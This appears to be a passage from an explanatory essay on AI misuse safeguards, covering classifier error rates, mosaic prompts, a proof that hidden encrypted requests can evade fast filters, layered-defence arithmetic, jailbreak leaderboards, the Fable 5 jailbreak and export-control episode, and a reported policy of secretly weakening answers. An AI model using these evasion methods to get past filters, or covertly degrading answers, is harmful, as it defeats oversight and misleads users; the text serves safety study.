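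The classifier blocks about 5,095 requests, and 95 of those blocks are correct, which is under 2%.

These rates resemble Anthropic's published ones, but the 95% comes from test jailbreaks on the 2025 system and the 0.05% from live traffic on the 2026 system. The figure of 100 harmful requests is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10,000 of the requests were harmful, about two thirds of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. With only 100, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 105,000 for half the blocks to be correct.

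Whether 5,000 mistaken blocks are too many depends on what happens to the blocked users. If they get an answer from a slightly weaker model, the harm to them is small and easy to justify when the harmful requests concern biological weapons. Closing an account after one flag would be much harder to justify, because the company would ban more than 50 innocent customers for every guilty one.

With the same figures, the classifier is more useful when people review what it flags. One in 100,000 of all requests is harmful, compared with about one in 54 of the flagged ones, and people can read 5,000 conversations. Reviewers might also wait for an account to collect several flags, but this helps less than it seems to because the mistakes are concentrated among certain users, such as a toxicologist who may trigger the classifier every working day.

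### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The calculation assumes that each request is either harmful or harmless. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a harmful project may consist entirely of harmless requests, which they call a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, is largely made up of functions that also appear in ordinary software, such as backup and encryption tools. Somebody could ask for each function in a separate conversation and then assemble the program themselves. The filter would classify every request correctly but fail to prevent them from building the ransomware.

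The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to join them, although the model may help with that too. In the paper's extreme example, a model that can output the letters of the alphabet supplies the parts of every forbidden text, but anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Mosaic prompts are therefore most useful to people who already have some expertise. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices, who would struggle to split up a process they don't understand.

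Glukhov and colleagues also proved that if the user and the model share a code the filter does not know, a filter that judges answers by their meaning must allow everything or nothing, because any innocent-looking answer could encode a forbidden one. They acknowledge that this proof does not cover systems that look at the prompt as well as the answer. Anthropic's whole-exchange classifier is such a system, and a user who wants to set up a code normally has to explain it to the model somewhere in the prompt.

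Mosaic prompts have no such fix, because the pieces may be spread across different conversations or accounts. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much a person learns about a forbidden subject from all of a model's answers together. A defence could keep this total below a limit, for instance by withholding answers at random, more often for questions that could reveal more. The researchers proved that any defence that guarantees such a limit also makes the model less useful to honest people, because honest users and attackers ask for the same information. The safety margin involves the same trade-off, but here it applies across many answers.

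The 2023 paper concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring. Developers have moved in that direction with verified access and with reviews of many requests together.

### A request that a fast filter cannot find

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a separate program that screens prompts can fail, even when the whole attack is in a single prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts applies only to the model, so it does not rule out using such a program as a defense.

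Their filter reads each prompt before the model does. It has only black-box access to the model, which means its makers may train it by sending prompts to the model and studying the answers, but it has no access to the model's weights or activations. The filter must let innocent prompts through and run much faster than the model. Without the speed requirement, a filter would make little sense, since a company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

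The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. The puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, and extra computers don't help because the steps must be done in order. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*.

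If *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴, which is 16. If *n* is hundreds of digits long and *t* is in the billions, the maker still finishes in a moment, while the solver must do billions of squarings one after another. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can do it much faster without knowing the two primes.

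The proof hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle:

1. A language model writes text by making random choices among likely next words. Ball and colleagues give a procedure that runs this backwards, so that anyone who knows the model's probabilities can recover the random bits from the finished text.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. A simple text generator then writes a prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of its random bits. The prompt reads like any other that the generator might write, perhaps a question about gardening.
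3. The researchers construct a model that recovers the bits from every prompt it receives, solves the puzzle if there is one, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The filter has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the hidden bits look random, exactly as they would in an innocent prompt. A filter that could tell the difference would have broken the puzzle.

The filter must therefore treat both kinds of prompt alike, so if it accepts nearly all the harmless ones, it also accepts nearly all the harmful ones.

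Two further theorems drop the assumption that the filter is faster than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, even filters slower than the model can't detect the hidden request, as long as they can't break ordinary cryptography. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts. If a watermark in a text can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden request.

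Ball and colleagues also consider filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For any safe model, they construct another that gives harmful answers, which no efficient filter can tell apart from the safe model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They again hide a puzzle, this time in the answer, that is too hard for the filter to solve. The answer is harmful because a mathematical stand-in for the outside world solves the puzzle and responds to the hidden message. The theorem is meant to represent cases in which nobody can predict what an answer will lead to. The paper's example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers.

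Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make an AI safe by attaching outside judgment to an untrusted intelligence. This counts against the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a modern proposal similar to the oracle, which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the requests and plans of more dangerous systems. Bengio's group accepts that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it guards. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

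### How far the theorems reach

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported on mathematical work of this kind and said that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". This is fair as a statement about guarantees, because nobody can promise a fast outside filter that works for every possible model. But the theorem about prompts shows only that a model exists for which the filter fails, and the researchers built that model for the purpose. Nobody trains Claude or GPT to look for an encrypted message in the random choices behind a question about gardening. An ordinary model would do so only if the user told it to, and the filter could read that instruction.

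Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. Such precedents are a good reason not to dismiss the result, though they do not make this particular attack likely.

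The prompt theorem also does not cover the answer. The constructed model decrypts the request and answers in plain language, which an output classifier could catch. To evade that classifier too, the attacker would need something like the theorem about outputs, which fits human misuse poorly because a person who wants to build a weapon needs instructions they can read, or at least decode. Harm that no efficient reader can detect in the text is closer to what early safety writers feared, an AI whose plans have consequences that its overseers cannot foresee.

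One assumption that holds in practice is that commercial filters need much less compute than the models they guard. Anthropic has worked hard to reduce the compute they need even further.

The theorems assume a filter that treats the model as a black box, but Anthropic's probes read the model's internal computation. The model in the proof has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so the request must appear somewhere in that computation. The theorems therefore don't rule out a probe that would catch the request, though they don't guarantee that one exists. Glukhov and colleagues, who also left internal methods out of their proofs, doubted that anyone could easily guarantee the reliability of such methods. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer, but the evidence is a record of failed attacks. A model built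 to deceive could presumably scramble its internal signals too.

Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe. A business that uses a model through an API, or an outside auditor without the weights, can usually only use text filters, which puts them close to the situation in the theorems.

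## Safeguards in layers and the Fable 5 case

No refusal or classifier stops every attack, so developers combine several safeguards, which security engineers call defence in depth. An attacker then has to get past all of them with the same request. How much protection this adds depends largely on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a model's refusals, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

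Now suppose that one attack in twenty gets past all three layers, perhaps because it disguises the request so well that neither the model nor the classifiers recognise it. Each layer can still miss 10% of attacks overall, but the joint miss rate is now about 5%, fifty times higher. Testing each layer separately gives 10% in both cases, so a developer has to attack the complete system to find out which applies.

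In practice, safeguard layers are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers often build a classifier from the same family of language models as the system it guards, and train both on the same known jailbreaks. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a separate classifier worked well because the two made different mistakes.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the safeguards together miss 5% of attempts, the attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts. The odds would be lower for an attacker who resends the same failed prompt and higher for one who learns from each failure.

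An attacker learns most when the system shows which layer stopped an attempt. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, an attacker who could beat the layers one at a time, keeping the part of the prompt that worked each time, would need around 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000. It is rarely that easy with a language model, because a change that gets past the second layer may undo the part that got past the first.

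Layers therefore make attacks take more effort and time, and the developer has to use that time to catch the attacker. Suppose that the chance of success is still 0.1% per attempt, and that 1% of failed attempts lead the developer to close the account. About one account in 11 then succeeds before it is closed. If 10% of failed attempts lead to closure, about one in 100 does. That would defeat most individuals, particularly if opening an account requires an identity check, but not an operation like the reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time for distillation. Against an attacker of that size, the developer has to identify the technique being used and train the safeguards to stop it.

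### FAR.AI's comparison

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the complete safeguards on four leading models. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

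The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. FAR.AI counted the combinations that passed the last round as universal jailbreaks.

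| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. The expert had not tuned them to any particular model, so someone who focused on Grok could presumably do better. The cheapest area was cyber, where FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

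FAR.AI credits the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but the researchers could only attack each company's system as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show how much any layer contributed. Progress was also uneven within a single company. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

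The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this method, if one exists. If 1,000 random trials all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Nobody has reason to think there are that many, but the test cannot rule it out.

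FAR.AI is right to call its standard a minimum. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are more expensive but work better against strong safeguards. They tested only chat, without tools or long tasks. Their automated judges missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers counted as successful, while wrongly counting only about 2% of failures as successes. The costs are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. However, the test could overstate the danger in one respect, because nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. A universal jailbreak in this test would not necessarily give an attacker working instructions for a weapon.

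The most worrying implication of the comparison is that someone Fable 5 refuses can go to Gemini or Grok instead. Anthropic's safeguards therefore protect the public mainly from capabilities that Fable 5 has and the less guarded models lack.

### Results before and after July

Before this, evaluators had broken every system they tested. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute said that the time needed for a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. More capable models were not much harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concluded that robustness comes from investment in engineering.

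In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reported a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with the model's clean record in FAR.AI's comparison, which tried only a sample of one family of attacks. One of the article's authors had also worked on that comparison.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the first results, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, as one would expect, since repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

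The tracker also measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks in fewer than 3% of cases. Google's previous generation of models was among the weakest in FAR.AI's test. The models and attacks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to infer one kind of robustness from another.

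### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's cyber capabilities, but its safeguards kept customers from using them. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) would fit a model built without those capabilities.

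Anthropic had earlier judged models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding flaws in software. It now argued that the safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable to release. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some kinds of AI development. Anthropic's own apps openly passed flagged requests on cybersecurity or biology to Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused flagged requests by default, but customers could choose to have Opus 4.8 retry them.

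### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic initially treated requests about AI development differently. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the 319-page system card published with the model described measures to make Fable 5 less effective at cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but its answers would be deliberately weaker, and users would not be told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

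Secrecy helps against attackers. An attacker who sees a block knows that this version of the request failed and another may work, while one who gets a poor answer with no explanation doesn't know whether to rephrase the request or give up. Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

But honest users lose the same information. A researcher whose training code performs badly would not know whether the idea was wrong, the model had made a mistake, or Anthropic had spoiled the answer. Even a rate of 0.03% would cast doubt on every answer in the field, because users could not tell which ones were affected.

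Critics objected within hours, including people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the purpose as well as the secrecy. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else who tried, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal.

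By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's other point, about inequality, because Anthropic still restricted who could use Fable 5 to build competing models, even if it openly sent those users elsewhere.

### The order of 12 June

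Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner that also sells access to Claude, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June, three days after the launch, it placed export controls on both models.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the two models, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nationality was an odd criterion for this problem, because a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, but export controls allowed the government to act within days.

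The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises several complaints that officials made to Axios. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government oversight of advanced models. Anthropic welcomed the order but released Fable 5 a week later, before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved the release. Officials also accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could happen.

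The Decoder took this second complaint as a demand for a model that nobody can hack, and replied that no developer can supply one. Anthropic had said much the same at launch. Given the theorems about prompts and filters, there is also no reason to expect a general guarantee. If the government really required safeguards that no one could bypass, it would in effect forbid the general release of any model with abilities it considered dangerous.

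That policy would be severe but coherent. Someone who thinks an ability is dangerous enough may reasonably not want classifiers to be the main barrier to its use, and Anthropic itself had held back models of this class for that kind of reason. The officials also had to judge the Amazon report quickly. Anthropic agrees that there was no accepted standard for how serious a jailbreak is or when a government should act. It had also just called its safeguards sufficient, so it was not the ideal judge of a report that they had failed.

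More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, signed an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws, but that other available models can do the same work. They also argued that the order deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese models with public weights were only months behind. Many security specialists had considered Fable 5's safeguards excessive on the day it came out.

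Anthropic replied mainly by testing other models on the same tasks. It reported that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried could write the one demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. On this evidence, the bypass had given Amazon's researchers nothing they could not have got from other models.

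Anthropic believes the bypass affected only the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. The comparison supports this for the vulnerabilities in the report. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5.

The two sides thus disagreed about what to measure. The officials focused on the fact that someone had got past the safeguards, whose strength was the reason for allowing the release. Anthropic and the letter's signatories focused on what an attacker would have gained, which was close to nothing. Both can be right, because a bypass with harmless results may still be a warning about the next one. How strong a warning it is depends on how far the technique extends.

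### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report for about two weeks and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour it described. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also increased false positives. Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Retraining a classifier on a reported attack nearly always helps against that attack, but a new variation may succeed more often. Anthropic did not report how often skilled people could get around the new classifier after studying it, which would be a more useful figure.

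Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the closest thing to a government finding on Fable 5's safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's brief summary of it, without results. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the export controls look more like a response to uncertainty than to a measured weakness.

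On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government was evidently more comfortable letting known organisations use a dangerous ability than letting anyone use it behind classifiers.

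Anthropic also promised to shorten the time between a breach and its repair. It opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. These measures use the delay that layered safeguards provide. In June the delay hardly mattered, because the researchers who found the bypass were not criminals and Anthropic could repair it while the model was offline. If the model had stayed on sale, anyone who knew the technique could have used it until the new classifier was ready.

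### How far fallback limits capability

Falling back to a weaker model is closer to a design restriction than an ordinary refusal is. A trained model that refuses a request has processed it and could have answered, but if Fable 5's input classifier flags a request, the stronger model never receives it. The request goes instead to Opus 4.8, which is less capable and has its own safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either, so an attacker would still have to get past those safeguards.

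But a classifier decides which requests get this treatment. A request it fails to flag reaches a model with all of Mythos 5's abilities, so the limit is only as reliable as the classifier.

The limit also works only where Opus 4.8 is less able than Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from independent testers in June that show how the gap varies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% with fallback on. When it counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. Fallback withheld almost nothing on these questions, which is good for students, but it would not keep this level of knowledge from anyone else either.

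The gap between the fallback model and the stronger one can be wide on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Opus 4.8 struggled for several sessions to produce the exploit that Hacktron AI needed against OpenAI, and the next model succeeded. On tasks like that, sending a request to the weaker model can stop an attack that would otherwise work. This protection will shrink as Anthropic replaces the fallback model with better ones, or as attackers learn to get more out of Opus 4.8, unless the stronger model improves as fast.

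Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks with many steps. Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of these tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 17.6% on tasks with a switch. Opus 4.8 by itself scored 15.8% on the whole test. The groups contain different tasks, so these rates don't measure how much Fable 5's early work helped. Still, after a switch the weaker model has whatever the stronger one already produced, and someone planning an attack might have the stronger model do the difficult but innocent-looking parts.

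None of these testers was trying to evade the classifiers, so their results show how much ability an honest user loses. The average loss was small. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, and Fable 5 still came first. The losses were heavy in the restricted fields, where Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A classifier this broad is hard to evade by slightly rewording a request, which is probably the best argument for regarding fallback as a partial limit on capability. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, it gave up some of that protection in exchange for usefulness.

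Outsiders found the limit difficult to study. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recorded switches between models in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. Anthropic can also change the classifiers at any time, so old measurements may no longer apply, whereas a restriction in the network itself would stay the same until someone retrained it.

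### Grading a breach

The June dispute might have been shorter if the government and Anthropic had agreed on how to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Security teams already grade ordinary software flaws with a common scoring system, CVSS, and use the scores to decide what to fix first. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

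The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many different tasks or targets does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn of it?

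They add the scores to get a provisional level. They may then raise it, for instance if one output is alarming on its own or no fix is expected, but they may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that moment would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to do exactly the same thing today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

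In November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* noted the strong resemblance to Anthropic's draft. The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
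| Scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework until then.

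If, as Anthropic says, the Amazon bypass offered no capability gain, it would rate at or near the bottom of either scale. That rating may be right, but it depends on who does the scoring and how thoroughly they investigate. The scorer has to estimate what the technique could produce, as well as what it produced in the report. The developer usually knows the model best, but also has the most to lose from a high score.

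Measuring every jailbreak against what is already available can lead developers to neglect some risks when safeguards are uneven. If Grok 4.5 can do a harmful task and a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same task adds little and scores low. This makes sense for Anthropic's own priorities, since an attacker could use Grok instead. But if every developer reasons this way, none will treat a task that several models can do as urgent, and the least guarded model will set the baseline for the others. A minimum standard such as FAR.AI's, under which every developer should stop known attacks regardless of what rivals allow, would complement the scales here.

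Both scales cover only cyber misuse. For biology, the research institute GovAI found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models or how much stronger they should get as models improve, and it made seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. A biological scale would need different rules from a cyber one, because a company can often patch the software that a jailbroken model has learned to attack, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen so quickly.

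Developers who adopt a severity scale expect a steady supply of jailbreaks and plan to rank them. Early safety writers instead proposed whitelisted or boxed AIs, which were supposed to make some dangerous computations or actions impossible, so a single failure would have refuted the design. Expecting failures has worked tolerably for ordinary software, because most flaws do limited harm before someone repairs them. It is less comfortable for AI abilities where one successful jailbreak could do great harm, because the developer can only hope that the first person to find a critical jailbreak reports it.

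### The November pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse must reach a higher standard before the pause ends. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Models already on sale remain available.

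The announcement came in an essay that also covered a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, intended to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

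In June Anthropic had faced a similar choice and released Fable 5 behind very broad classifiers. It could presumably have done the same again, but it didn't. This suggests that broader classifiers would either no longer protect well enough against the new models' abilities or block too much to leave a product worth selling.

Withholding a model is the most dependable safeguard against misuse by customers, because they cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access. OpenAI used this method with GPT-2 in 2019, and it has the same weaknesses now. It does not protect against staff, thieves or the model itself, and it protects the public only until another company releases a comparable model. Partly for that reason, Amodei wants legislation that would, among other things, let regulators stop the deployment of models that do not meet safety requirements.

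Anthropic will need some way to decide when its filters are good enough. The severity scales don't provide one, because they grade individual jailbreaks after someone has found them. FAR.AI's minimum standard doesn't provide one either. Fable 5 resisted every attack in that test in July, but Anthropic evidently wants more before it releases Fable 5's successors.

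## Removing dangerous capabilities from the model

Withholding a model also withholds everything harmless that it can do. Developers could instead release a model that lacks only the dangerous ability, so that a failed refusal or classifier would not expose it. Pretraining does not let developers control each ability separately, which was Yudkowsky's main objection to limiting a general AI. But developers choose the training text, and a model trained on no text about a subject may never learn it.

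### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, many of them at the nonprofit EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted a safeguard for models with public weights, because anyone can train away those models' refusals.

The filter has two stages. First, software searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents about risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those that are about the risky subject. A news story that mentions pathogens twice might pass, while a paper on making a virus more infectious would not. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

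The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the most heavily filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. For another model, they used the classifier on that final set and removed only about 5% of it.

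Testing which knowledge a model lacks is surprisingly hard. The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on risky biology with four options per question, and found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models on a version that has them rate each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

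The models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the general tests because those subjects overlap with what the filter removes, so the models may still be less useful to a virologist.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, often fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers admit this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of collecting the text. The WMDP material reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to get. But only one attacker has to succeed,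 because that person can publish the retrained model.

### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through online search.

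O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could read the paper themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so for a long project, where the model could find and combine dozens of papers that a novice would not understand.

Circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations, partly closes this gap. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract, and filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted the range of attacks best. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstracts.

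The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the risky documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the concepts to guess better.

### Filtering single words

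A document filter discards harmless sentences along with dangerous ones, and it misses dangerous sentences in harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French although OpenAI trained it on English documents, because a few of them quoted French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

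Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it from a model while preserving what the model learned about biology, a neighbouring subject. A small classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They tried letting the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, and also tried replacing those tokens with a blank marker.

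Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. The researchers measured that loss by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation they had used with token filtering and blank markers, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

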